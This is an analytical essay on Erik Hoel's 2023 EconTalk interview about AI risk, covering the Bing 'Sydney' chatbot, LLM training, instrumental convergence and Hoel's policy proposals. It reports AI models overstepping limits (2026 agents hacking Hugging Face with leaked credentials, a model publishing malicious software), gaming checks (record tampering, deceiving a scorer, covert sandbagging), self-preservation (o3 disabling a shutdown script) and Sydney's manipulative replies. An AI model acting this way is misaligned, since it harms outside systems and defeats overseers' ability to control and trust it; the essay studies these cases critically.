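# Erik Hoel on EconTalk: "The Threat to Humanity from AI" (2023)

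## The episode, the Bing chatbot that prompted it, and how such systems are trained

*Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023) is episode 887 of EconTalk, a weekly podcast on which the economist Russ Roberts interviews authors and researchers. Roberts works at Shalem College in Jerusalem and at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. His guest, Erik Hoel, is a neuroscientist and novelist who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. For 85 minutes they discuss whether artificial intelligence (AI) threatens the human species, as nuclear weapons and climate change do. Hoel argues that it does and that the public should press for limits on it.

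Roberts and Hoel recorded the conversation on 6 March 2023, and EconTalk released it on 3 April. On 14 March OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model that ChatGPT had been running on. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The episode therefore came out during a public argument that had not yet begun when they recorded it.

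Hoel had appeared on EconTalk once before, in *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). There he criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for resting on a moral theory that leads to unacceptable conclusions. Roberts opened the 2023 episode by saying that Hoel was the first person to have actually alarmed him about AI. He had interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 about the book *Superintelligence* and remained a sceptic. He had since talked to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubted the technology, and Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who was not at all frightened. Roberts changed his mind less because of an argument than because of "a bad feeling in the pit of my stomach" when he read Hoel.

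Hoel had been a sceptic too. He did his doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness, which asks how the brain produces experience, and he recalled that around 2008 his professors warned students away from AI as a field that had been dead for sixty years. As late as 2017 he argued in print against the possibility of superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any human's. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no single learning method does best on every possible problem. Hoel writes in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* that if the argument were right, programs for single tasks should have kept improving rapidly while anything resembling general intelligence, the ability to reason across many subjects, fell far behind. He gave the argument up after systems trained only to continue text proved able to handle a wide range of subjects.

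Roberts had invited Hoel to discuss that essay and an earlier one, *I am Bing, and I am evil*. The earlier essay is a call to activism that Hoel published on the day *The New York Times* printed a long conversation with Microsoft's new chatbot. He had spent the night before reading other users' screenshots of the chatbot on Reddit. *How to navigate* followed a week later and answers common objections.

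### What Sydney did in February 2023

Microsoft presented its new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. Its chatbot ran on a large language model from OpenAI, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot was "Sydney", and the chatbot used that name for itself in some conversations. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch.

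Some of the strange conversations were petty. In one that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the chatbot insisted that the date was 12 February 2022. When the user answered that his phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone might have a virus. The chatbot also repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). WFAE (2023) reported that this began only after O'Brien asked the chatbot whether Microsoft should shut it down.

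The conversation that made the front page was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *Times*. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) quoted his verdict that the system was "not ready for human contact", and noted that a second columnist, Ben Thompson, had similarly bizarre exchanges. Hoel's two accounts of the Roose conversation differ on how much of it was Roose's doing. In *How to navigate* he writes that the chatbot tried to break up the reporter's marriage "without any prompting to do so". On air he told Roberts that Roose "knew the gold that he was getting" and perhaps leaned into it, but that Sydney had started a lot of it.

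The order of events in the published transcript, as Pringle (2023) describes it in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, favours the version Hoel gave on air. The conversation began harmlessly. Roose then asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that stays hidden and repressed. The chatbot produced its best-known lines about wanting to be free, powerful and alive, and a list of destructive acts such as hacking websites, only after that question. Roose admitted that he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone (Fortune, 2023), so he invited the menacing replies. But nothing in these accounts suggests that he invited the declarations of love. The chatbot announced that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and when he replied that he was happily married, it told him that he was not. He tried to change the subject but could not make it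 stop. At one point he asked for help with buying a rake, and by WHYY's account it gave him sensible advice and then went back to love.

Hoel took his essay's title from Sydney's line "I am Bing, and I am evil." Roberts had thought the line was a joke, but Hoel assured him that the chatbot really had produced it. In the essay, a user asks Sydney which video game character it relates to most, and Sydney picks the evil AI from the game *Portal*. Hoel quotes the line as an example of how well Sydney could play that part. Podcast listeners would not have known that it was playing a part.

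Roberts had wondered whether Roose wrote Sydney's answers himself. Hoel also worried that the Reddit screenshots might be fake, and he says in a footnote that he could not verify them. He trusted them because so many different users were reporting the same kind of thing. Microsoft's reaction is better evidence, since the company did not dispute the reports and changed the product within days. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president there, did tell NPR that these were a handful of cases out of a million tester previews. His point about frequency is fair, because people post the conversations that go wrong rather than the many dull ones, and Hoel concedes that Sydney's average output was "quite banal".

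### Masks, and the limits Microsoft set

Hoel explained on EconTalk that a language model can wear any mask, writing evil or good things depending on which mask the user asks for. The mask stays on until another one overrides it, because the model lacks a human actor's sense of when to drop the act. Sometimes the user asks for a very nice story, but the output drifts and the mask turns out to be a horrific one.

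This happens because the model chooses each word based on the entire conversation so far, not just the last question. Once the conversation contains a few hostile or lovesick replies, more of the same becomes the most likely continuation, and each new reply adds another example. Hoel said this is how a long conversation establishes "almost a personality". He had also noticed that many of the worst cases began with the chatbot talking about itself.

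Microsoft gave a similar diagnosis in *The new Bing & Edge*, writing that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". It capped conversations at five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Each new session began with none of the earlier text. The caps took effect on 17 February, and within a week Microsoft had raised them to six and sixty, according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023). Users discovered the limit on self-reference, which Hoel also mentions, by running into it. The Bloomberg reporter whose story The Star carried clicked on a question Bing had suggested about how it felt to be a search engine, and the chatbot declined to continue. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney, it ended the chat.

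Hoel did not find this reassuring. He said Microsoft had put the "butler mask" back on, and that something close to insanity lies underneath all such systems. The mask metaphor combines two ideas that do not fit together well: that the model can wear any mask, in which case Sydney was one more mask and the butler hid no true face, and that Sydney was the true face, in which case the model was not simply playing whatever part the text suggested. The evidence from February fits the first idea better, since the behaviour depended heavily on what users asked and how long they continued. Hoel himself told Roberts that Sydney had no goals beyond what its prompts gave it. His practical worry applies in either case: Microsoft had only made the conversations that led to such text harder to have, and had not removed the model's ability to produce it.

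### "Just autocomplete"

A common reply was that a chatbot only completes text, like the suggestions on a phone. Roberts put a version of this to Hoel, saying that if he asks ChatGPT for a love poem in the style of Dr. Seuss, it writes "love is a", looks through the millions of sentences in its database that begin that way, and picks a word that followed, sometimes the most common one and sometimes a surprising one. On this view, ChatGPT is a slightly smarter version of Gmail, which suggests three replies at the bottom of an email.

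Roberts was right about the surprise. Chatbots usually draw the next word at random, in proportion to its probability, because always taking the likeliest word produces flat prose. Hoel corrected him about the database, since the model has no lookup table. Such a table would not be useful, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences, so almost any prompt longer than a sentence has never occurred before and would have no entry. The model is instead a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its simple units influence one another. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word.

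Training sets the weights. The network reads a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the next word, and a program then compares these with the word that the writer actually used. The error, or loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next word | all the words before it)

If the network gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, and moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's example of a sentence to complete, which Fortune quoted, is "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The models learn grammar, facts about the world and some of the writers' biases from billions of such sentences. In a second stage, human reviewers follow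 written guidelines to "fine-tune" the model's answers.

Hoel explained the first stage with a story. Alien neuroscientists, far more advanced than we are, want a child to do well in maths. They give the child a test and record the child's whole brain during it. The child gets 50% of the answers right. From the recording, the aliens can see which answers would have been correct if a particular neuron had not fired. Without explaining any maths, they work backwards through the brain and rewire it until the child scores 80% or even 100% on the same test. The child then scores 80% on a new test too. The rewiring has given the child some knowledge of maths, but the aliens cannot say where it is or what form it takes.

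The analogy is right on the main point, that nobody writes facts or responses into a language model. Training works backwards from errors to changes in the connections, and whoever runs it needs no theory of what the connections mean. But the child in the story starts with a working brain that already gets half the questions right, whereas a network starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Hoel also assumes that the child improves on the new test. Rewiring for one short test could just as well produce a child who has memorised its answers, and networks do memorise when they are trained too many times on too little text. Experiments show that networks also learn things that carry over to new text, but this depends on the size and variety of the training text.

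Roberts also asked what the aliens would be correcting towards, since an essay on the Enlightenment has no right answer as a maths test does. Hoel suggested imagining that they show the network half of a Reddit comment and adjust it until it produces the other half reasonably well. The right answer is then whatever the person wrote next. This helps to explain Sydney, because such training rewards a good imitation of the text, even if the text is false or cruel, and people have written many quarrels, love letters and stories about rogue computers.

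Hoel answers the objection that these systems only do autocomplete by arguing that a simple task can demand complicated abilities. To continue a story well, for example, a network needs some grasp of why people do things. In *How to navigate* he adds two comparisons. One influential school of neuroscientists, including Karl Friston, holds that the brain works by minimising surprise, which sounds no more impressive than completing text. And evolution optimised human beings "merely" to spread their genes, an example he credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, yet nobody would conclude that human beings are harmless gene-spreaders. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the systems as autocomplete, but it does not show that any particular model has dangerous abilities, which requires testing the model. Roberts was about right when he said that a system that completes text is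 not necessarily stupid, and that resembling what brains do does not make it a brain.

### The black box

Hoel's most important conclusion from how neural networks learn was that they are black boxes. Programmers can read an ordinary program line by line and see how it will react, but people can only observe a neural network's output without understanding its inner workings. "We have no idea how ChatGPT or Bing actually works", he writes in *How to navigate*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the term differently at the time, telling NPR that the data behind chatbots was something of a black box because companies did not disclose it. Publishing everything would not resolve Hoel's complaint, because people would still not understand how the networks work.

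Roberts answered that the human brain is also a black box. Nobody knows how twelve years of schooling turn a child into a mathematician, theories of maths teaching keep changing, and no one can directly add the ability to do calculus. The reply has some force, because people live and work every day with minds they cannot inspect. But they also have long experience of how other people behave, while Microsoft had very little experience of how Sydney would behave in February 2023.

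A network is in one respect easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every weight and signal exactly, change any of them and run the same sentence again. But they lack an account of what the numbers mean, which the field of interpretability tries to supply. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, traced how one of its models wrote rhyming couplets. They found that the model often represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line, a kind of planning that no one would expect from the word "autocomplete". In 2026 researchers can identify many of the concepts that a large model represents and follow parts of its computation, but no one can fully explain how such a model arrives at its answers. Hoel's description of these systems as "complete black boxes" was close to the truth in 2023 but is now too strong.

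## The argument that machines smarter than people are a danger

Roberts began by asking Hoel for his central argument. Hoel gave it in pieces, partly on air and partly in the two essays, and he never numbered the steps. In order, they are:

1. Language models are already more general than most people, and by 2025 to 2030 they could match or exceed any living person in intelligence.
2. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so whatever acts intelligently is intelligent, whether or not it is conscious.
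3. People cannot understand or predict beings much smarter than themselves, and such beings may displace them.
4. Almost any goal gives a smart enough system reason to preserve itself and to escape new instructions.

Hoel concludes that AI threatens the human species, and that people can accept this without believing any particular story about how the disaster would happen.

### Narrow, general and superhuman

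On EconTalk, Hoel distinguished how many things an AI can do from how well it does them. A narrow AI does one thing. He said a chess program is no threat to humanity because it only plays chess, and he said much the same of self-driving cars. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers many subjects but may handle them badly. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he adds that every superintelligence must be general, but an AGI could be dumber than a human.

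Hoel thought the models of early 2023 already had the range of a general intelligence, though they made up sources and their answers were unreliable and full of filler. On the podcast he called them more general than the vast majority of people. In his essay he even wrote that ChatGPT was arguably more general than "any human alive", because it could say something mostly right about almost any topic on Wikipedia. But that tests knowledge, while his own definition of general intelligence requires reasoning, and the models of 2023 often failed at short puzzles that most adults could solve.

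Hoel considered the dates a possibility one could "easily imagine", given the progress of the previous two years. He also told Roberts that the problem might arrive in five years or in fifty, and he wrote that progress might stall with models that make great search engines but mediocre experts.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could sit far above us. Hoel disagrees, arguing that human beings are all "the same make and model" and that we notice differences between people only because we look from so close. AI systems reach human results by very different mechanisms, so the range of possible minds is probably large and may include some far more capable than ours. This makes superintelligence more plausible, but it doesn't show how hard a superintelligence would be to build.

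The evidence since then mostly favours Hoel. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer, broke into real companies' systems without human help. But models' abilities are uneven. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not have covered so much in six days without it, but it made errors of judgement that they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. Models now outperform nearly everyone at some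 difficult work, but not yet every person at everything, and Hoel's timeframe runs until 2030.

### Acting intelligently, having goals and being conscious

Roberts granted that a language model could pass an exam, but objected, "It's not going to have desires." Later he suggested that the Sydney transcript had frightened him because it read like a horror story, but perhaps only because he had heard such words from people before and was imagining the sinister character himself. A robot might comfort him in the same way when he was sad, although he would know that it did not care about him.

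Hoel agreed that people would often read too much into these systems. He doubts that language models are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one. But he thinks the danger comes from intelligence, which he calls a functional concept, one defined by what a thing does. A Western town on a film set is fake because it cannot do what a town does. Nobody can spend the night in the hotel, and there is nothing behind the saloon door. For Hoel, a system that answers exam questions correctly has real intelligence, because it has done what intelligence does. He makes an exception for tricks such as the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a man hidden inside.

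Hoel treats consciousness separately because science has no agreed account of it. He and Johannes Kleiner published an argument that, for any system that behaves as if it were conscious, one can describe another that behaves identically but is unconscious according to a given theory. Behaviour therefore cannot establish whether a system is conscious, although it can show whether the system is good at exams.

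Philosophers have disputed the claim about intelligence too. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. He argued that it behaves intelligently but has the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody could build such a machine, but the example shows that whether we call a system intelligent may depend on how it produces its behaviour. Whether the system is dangerous depends much less on this, since perfect instructions for a cyberattack would do the same harm if Block's machine had looked them up.

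Roberts's point about desires is harder to answer. In the essay Hoel moves quickly from "if something acts intelligent, it is intelligent" to "If it acts like an agent, it is an agent," but the two claims require different evidence. A model can answer a thousand exam questions without trying to bring anything about. Evidence that a system has a goal, in Hoel's functional sense, would be that it finds another route to the same result when something gets in the way. A chess program does this on the board without needing feelings. Sydney produced many declarations of love but made no plan to end anyone's marriage. So Roberts was right that Sydney had no desires worth worrying about, but he was wrong if he meant that a system must be conscious to have goals.

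Hoel thinks the danger is worse if AI is "just" a machine, though some people may find that reassuring. If in two hundred years the Earth holds only AIs "going about their inscrutable mechanical goals", and none of them feels anything, we will have extinguished consciousness. He returned to this when Roberts mentioned people who would regard AI as the next stage of humanity and would not mourn our extinction. Such a successor, he said, might not be conscious. This removes the consolation that AI would carry on after us, but it concerns how much we would lose, not how likely the loss is.

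### Extinct humans, wildlife and the Luddites

Hoel told Roberts that about 300,000 years ago, roughly nine human species shared the planet, some of them probably as intelligent as our ancestors or nearly so. Only ours is left, and he thinks we probably exterminated the rest. He is more certain in The Intrinsic Perspective, where he writes, "We almost certainly killed them," and dismisses the academic debate as quibbling. He then concedes that perhaps there was no war and the others were simply out-competed. He compares AI companies to a tribe of Neanderthals who invite *Homo sapiens* to share their fire because the newcomers might improve the hunting. Roberts said the comparison made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and opened him to the more analytical arguments.

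The research does not support "almost certainly". Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for thousands of years. The two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry between 1 and 2% Neanderthal DNA. Direct signs of killing are rare, though one skeleton from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that may have come from a modern human's spear. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations that faced no competition from modern humans. Inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in small groups and random swings in births and deaths were together enough to make extinction likely within 10,000 years, even if Neanderthals were our equals in mind and culture. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from the Rhône valley whose lineage had lived apart from other Neanderthals for some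 50,000 years, which is consistent with small, isolated groups. The last known fossils of *Homo erectus*, another species on Hoel's list, come from Java and are more than 100,000 years old, well before the earliest firm evidence of modern humans in the region.

Modern humans may still have finished off populations that were already fragile, and most researchers think that our arrival played some part. Hoel could also reply, correctly, that a species can go extinct by being out-competed as well as by being killed. But his argument depends on Neanderthals having died out because they were less intelligent, which nobody has shown. The comparison is also weak because Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same game and shelter, while AI systems need chips and electricity, which for now people make and supply.

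Hoel's comparison with wildlife works better. He had recently found an injured rabbit outside his door, felt responsible for it and called an animal rescue service. Then he went home and ate a pizza with pork on it. A rabbit could not understand this behavior. People may like the animals next door, he said, but they will build a parking lot over them, "and they'll never know why". Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) describes the worry as disregard for individual people, which requires no malice. That reading is right, because people who build parking lots don't hate rabbits.

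The analogy shows that when one side is much more intelligent, the weaker side depends on what the stronger side cares about, but it doesn't show what an AI would care about. People build parking lots because they want the land, so Hoel still needs a reason to think that machines would want something we need. It is also less alarming not to understand someone's reasoning when their purpose is clear. Patients rarely understand each decision a surgeon makes, but they know what the operation is for. Finally, people choose how to train an AI and can test it before they rely on it, while rabbits had no part in making us. Hoel would answer that people do not understand what the training produces.

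Even a friendly superintelligence troubles Hoel. He told Roberts that everyone now knows people who are cleverer at something, but everyone also has something of their own to contribute. A machine that surpassed people at everything would make them inconsequential without harming anyone. It would even hold a more empathetic conversation than a person, because it could mimic empathy so well.

This is why he rejects the comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They were fighting for their jobs, and the machines replaced strength and dexterity. "We conquered the world through our intelligence", he said, so a machine that replaces intelligence has no precedent. The distinction is less clear than he suggests. Pocket calculators replaced a kind of mental work without threatening anybody, and human beings had brains like ours for tens of thousands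 of years before they built a city, which suggests that our dominance owes much to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. But a language model learns from much of that knowledge, and many copies of it can work together, so the history of job losses is a poor guide to the danger. Hoel calls every individual AI "an army waiting to happen" in *I am Bing*, where he imagines an escaped system copying itself a million times.

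### The AI that was told to move a box

When Roberts asked whether Sydney might one day refuse to let its makers correct it, Hoel said it could not. He called such systems "very unthreatening" because they got distracted and could not hold a plan together, but said they would become threatening if they got better at pursuing goals and keeping things in mind. He then used the example of a much more capable successor, "Sydney 12.0", to explain why a machine might want what people need.

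Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate aims of staying in existence, gaining resources and avoiding being redirected. For example, a system told to carry a box across a room would fail if its computer lost power, so it has a reason to keep running, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. It would also fail if its user gave it a different task, so it has a reason to get away from the user. The same reasoning applies to making paperclips or almost any other goal. Hoel traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked it out in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later named it.

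A little arithmetic shows what the example assumes. Let *q* be the chance that someone interrupts the system before it finishes, and *r* the chance that resisting interruption spoils the task. If nothing else can go wrong, a system that cooperates succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and one that resists succeeds with probability 1 − *r*. A system that cares only about success will therefore resist whenever

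*r* < *q*

The box is a poor example of a sound point. Moving it takes a minute and hardly anyone would interrupt, so *q* is close to zero, and running away from the user is a bad way to get it moved. For a project that lasts months, *q* is much larger, and *r* is smaller for a more intelligent system because it is better at resisting.

The argument also requires the system to care about nothing except success. If it gives enough weight to obeying its user, resistance stops being worthwhile even when *r* is below *q*. Hoel stipulates that the machine is "hell bent" on its original goal "because I'm an AI", and in *How to navigate* he calls the resulting loss of control inevitable. That is too strong, because instrumental convergence only describes what follows if developers build a single-minded system. Whether they will is a difficult empirical question, because training does not let them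 set the weight on obedience directly.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had learned to leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

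Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly inferred that a scorer would check their logs and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive this imaginary scorer. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They used login credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet, and eventually ran their own programs on the company's servers. Many recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their assignment, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also reported, and most carried on.

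This is good evidence for one part of instrumental convergence. An ordinary goal, passing a test, led the agents to acquire access and resources that nobody had offered them. They also kept complicated projects going for days, without the incoherence that made Sydney harmless.

The agents treated their own survival quite differently from what the box example suggests. They considered an agent "poisoned" once it had seen a flag, because they expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. Other agents recruited the poisoned ones, and those with little computing budget left, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own runs. One agent allowed such a test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget and hesitated to throw away its chance, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had invented one of these experiments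 decided minutes before submitting its own work that the risk was too high, and withdrew.

These agents treated continued existence as a means, and gave it up when it no longer seemed useful. That is consistent with instrumental convergence, but it counts against Hoel's suggestion in *How to navigate* that intelligent systems will develop self-preservation as a habit, as living creatures have. The agents did preserve their work. They backed up notes in case their computers were reset, and the agent that had started the message board handed its research to a newcomer with the same exercise and a bigger budget. The story of the box gives no reason to expect that an agent would end its own run to help others pass. One researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain this behavior.

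The investigation also did not find agents fleeing from their users. They tampered with records in about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But nobody established what they would have done if a person had ordered them to stop. OpenAI limited the investigation to one period and seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and the model they used for analysis had taken part in the attack.

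Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about motives in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked password from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. In some cases the models had tried to abandon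 the exercise, which Hoel's box-mover would not do.

Experiments in which a model faces shutdown test self-preservation more directly. In some that Palisade Research ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model disabled the script that was about to shut it down, but it was partway through a set of problems and may have done so only to finish them. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Hoel's, that capable agents will sometimes do serious harm while carrying out an ordinary task, without any drive to survive.

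### A danger without a particular story

Hoel thinks that writers such as Bostrom hurt their case by being too specific, because people who are told that an AI in charge of a paperclip factory might turn everyone into paperclips start to quibble about whether that could really happen. "You don't need to find one particular doomsday scenario convincing", he writes in *How to navigate*. Shortly before that, he describes a scenario of his own, in which engineered germs spread silently for a month before everybody begins to cough.

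Hoel is right that one can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. An amateur who plays the world chess champion will lose, and can know this without predicting a single move. But the amateur also knows that the champion is trying to win. In Hoel's argument, the only comparable reason to expect machines to act against people is instrumental convergence, which holds only for systems that pursue their goals single-mindedly. Without a scenario, it is also hard to say how likely the disaster is or which precautions would prevent it. The Hugging Face attack is more useful here than the paperclip example because it has actual steps that people can examine: an impossible task, a shared software store and a mistaken belief about the scorer.

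## The case for slowing AI down, and Roberts's doubts

Hoel does not think people need to agree on a disaster scenario before they worry about AI, or have a finished plan before they act. He asked Roberts to imagine someone in 1970 who was convinced that climate change would become a serious problem. That person could not have known which technologies would help or which governments would cooperate. The useful thing to do was to protest and make climate change a public issue. Hoel said people who work on AI safety should likewise be honest about how scared they are, because humans rarely deal with a danger until they get worked up about it.

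On air, Hoel suggested that AI companies should have to meet benchmarks. Under public pressure, they would agree, perhaps voluntarily, not to build anything significantly smarter than every living human. They would give each new model a broad set of cognitive tests to make sure it did not beat every human on every part. A model within that limit could still give decent answers on almost any subject, which is all a profitable search engine needs.

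His essays go further. In *I am Bing* he recommends "panic, lobbying, and outrage" and says it is time to throw soup on OpenAI's office doors, as climate protesters had thrown it on a van Gogh behind glass. He had hated that protest but came to think that some panic of that kind keeps political will alive. He also signed a petition to unplug Bing. In a footnote, he rules out violence as immoral and self-defeating.

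*How to navigate* calls for slowing research at companies like Google and Microsoft. It also suggests barring AI systems from the internet, or letting them read websites but not write to them, and making companies legally responsible for what their models produce. Liability would have made the business much less lucrative, since the models made so much up, and Hoel urged rich donors to fund a lawsuit that would take the question to the Supreme Court. The Court was already considering a related case, *Gonzalez v. Google*. During the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts does not cover text written by an AI, but the Court resolved the case in May 2023 without interpreting that law. Hoel got something close to what he wanted in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI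 over her son's suicide, partly under the law on defective products.

Hoel's confidence in activism comes from how humanity has handled two earlier threats, nuclear weapons and global warming. Only two nuclear bombs have been used in war, and only nine countries have such weapons. Forecasts of global warming have come down to around 3°C by 2100, if governments keep their promises. Hoel gives humanity a D on both and argues that any passing grade is enough.

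The climate example is less encouraging than Hoel suggests. The world now emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as it did in 1970, and the forecasts improved largely because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap. Activists helped by winning subsidies for them, but that took about fifty years, and Hoel thinks machines could surpass us by 2030. He also compares research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, to carbon capture: it might help one day, but nobody should rely on it. Yet much of the progress on climate came from technology whose promise was also uncertain at first.

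Hoel found reasons for both worry and hope in the record of laboratory leaks. He thinks COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, which nobody has established, and he told Roberts that people who cannot control their own virus research will struggle to control superhuman machines. Later he said it was astounding how rarely viruses escape, given how many laboratories handle them, and that for existential threats "sometimes all you need is sort of a middling job". If he is right about COVID-19, a middling job allowed millions of deaths. Humanity was able to recover from that, which it could not do after an extinction.

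### Battleships and alarm clocks

All this depends on there being few companies to pressure. Hoel borrowed the idea from George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". Orwell argued that if anyone could make an atomic bomb as cheaply as a bicycle or an alarm clock, the world might fall back into barbarism, though it might also be rid of the police state. If a bomb was as hard to produce as a battleship, a few great powers would hold it and avoid large wars, in "a peace that is no peace". Hoel compared leading AI to the battleship. He put the cost of running ChatGPT at about $600,000 a day and expected costs to rise. He said at most ten companies could compete, and perhaps only three. He thought they would be easier to control than nuclear powers because Microsoft has no army and is "a big bureaucracy with good snacks and stock options".

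Hoel was right about the leaders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Hoel doubted that start-ups would matter. Anthropic was a start-up in 2023, but it has needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

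But unlike a battleship, a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Hoel told Roberts that this had just happened to Facebook's parent company, Meta, which had lent its LLaMA model to researchers. Somebody put the whole thing on 4chan, an unruly internet forum. Hoel predicted that Facebook would never release another model to academics, but in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including businesses, and more versions followed. The best downloadable models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leaders. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and work well, according to a report by two House committee chairs that The Record described in November 2026.

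So a ceiling that bound only the leading American companies might hold for less than a year. Hoel's partial answer is that Chinese companies and open-source developers often copy published techniques, so they would slow down too if the leading companies did. He also hoped that the Chinese government would step in. A Chinese researcher had told him that anyone who tried to build superintelligence there would go into "a hole forever", and he cited a shutdown of Bitcoin mining in 2017, though China closed its Bitcoin exchanges that year and didn't ban mining until 2021. Those bans still show that the government will shut down a profitable industry, but it has let its AI companies keep building.

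### What Roberts doubted

Roberts found it implausible that anyone could stop the research. He imagined luring the world's thousand best AI researchers into an auditorium and sending them into space with plenty of servers. Since nobody is going to do that, he thought, people will keep improving AI, because wanting to understand and improve things is part of being human. Hoel replied that only a few companies matter, and that societies already restrain stronger desires. Everyone wants energy, but hardly anyone proposes to burn all the fossil fuel in the ground. Human cloning supports his argument better, although nobody stood to make hundreds of billions of dollars from it. Scientists have been curious about it for decades, yet many countries ban it and no one is known to have cloned a person.

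Roberts teased Hoel about the proposed test, saying "Eric, you're so naive," and pointed out that a company could train its model to do badly on it. Hoel conceded that a test would never be enough alone but said it could be one part of a larger plan. Roberts's objection looks stronger now, because in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, although nobody had set out to train it to. A model that scores badly on a test may therefore still be able to do the task.

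The ceiling has another weakness, which neither man mentioned. Hoel would forbid only a system that beats every human on *all* parts of the test, so his rule would allow a model that was superhuman at hacking but mediocre at one other thing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were uneven in this way. Separate limits on dangerous abilities would make more sense than one limit on overall intelligence.

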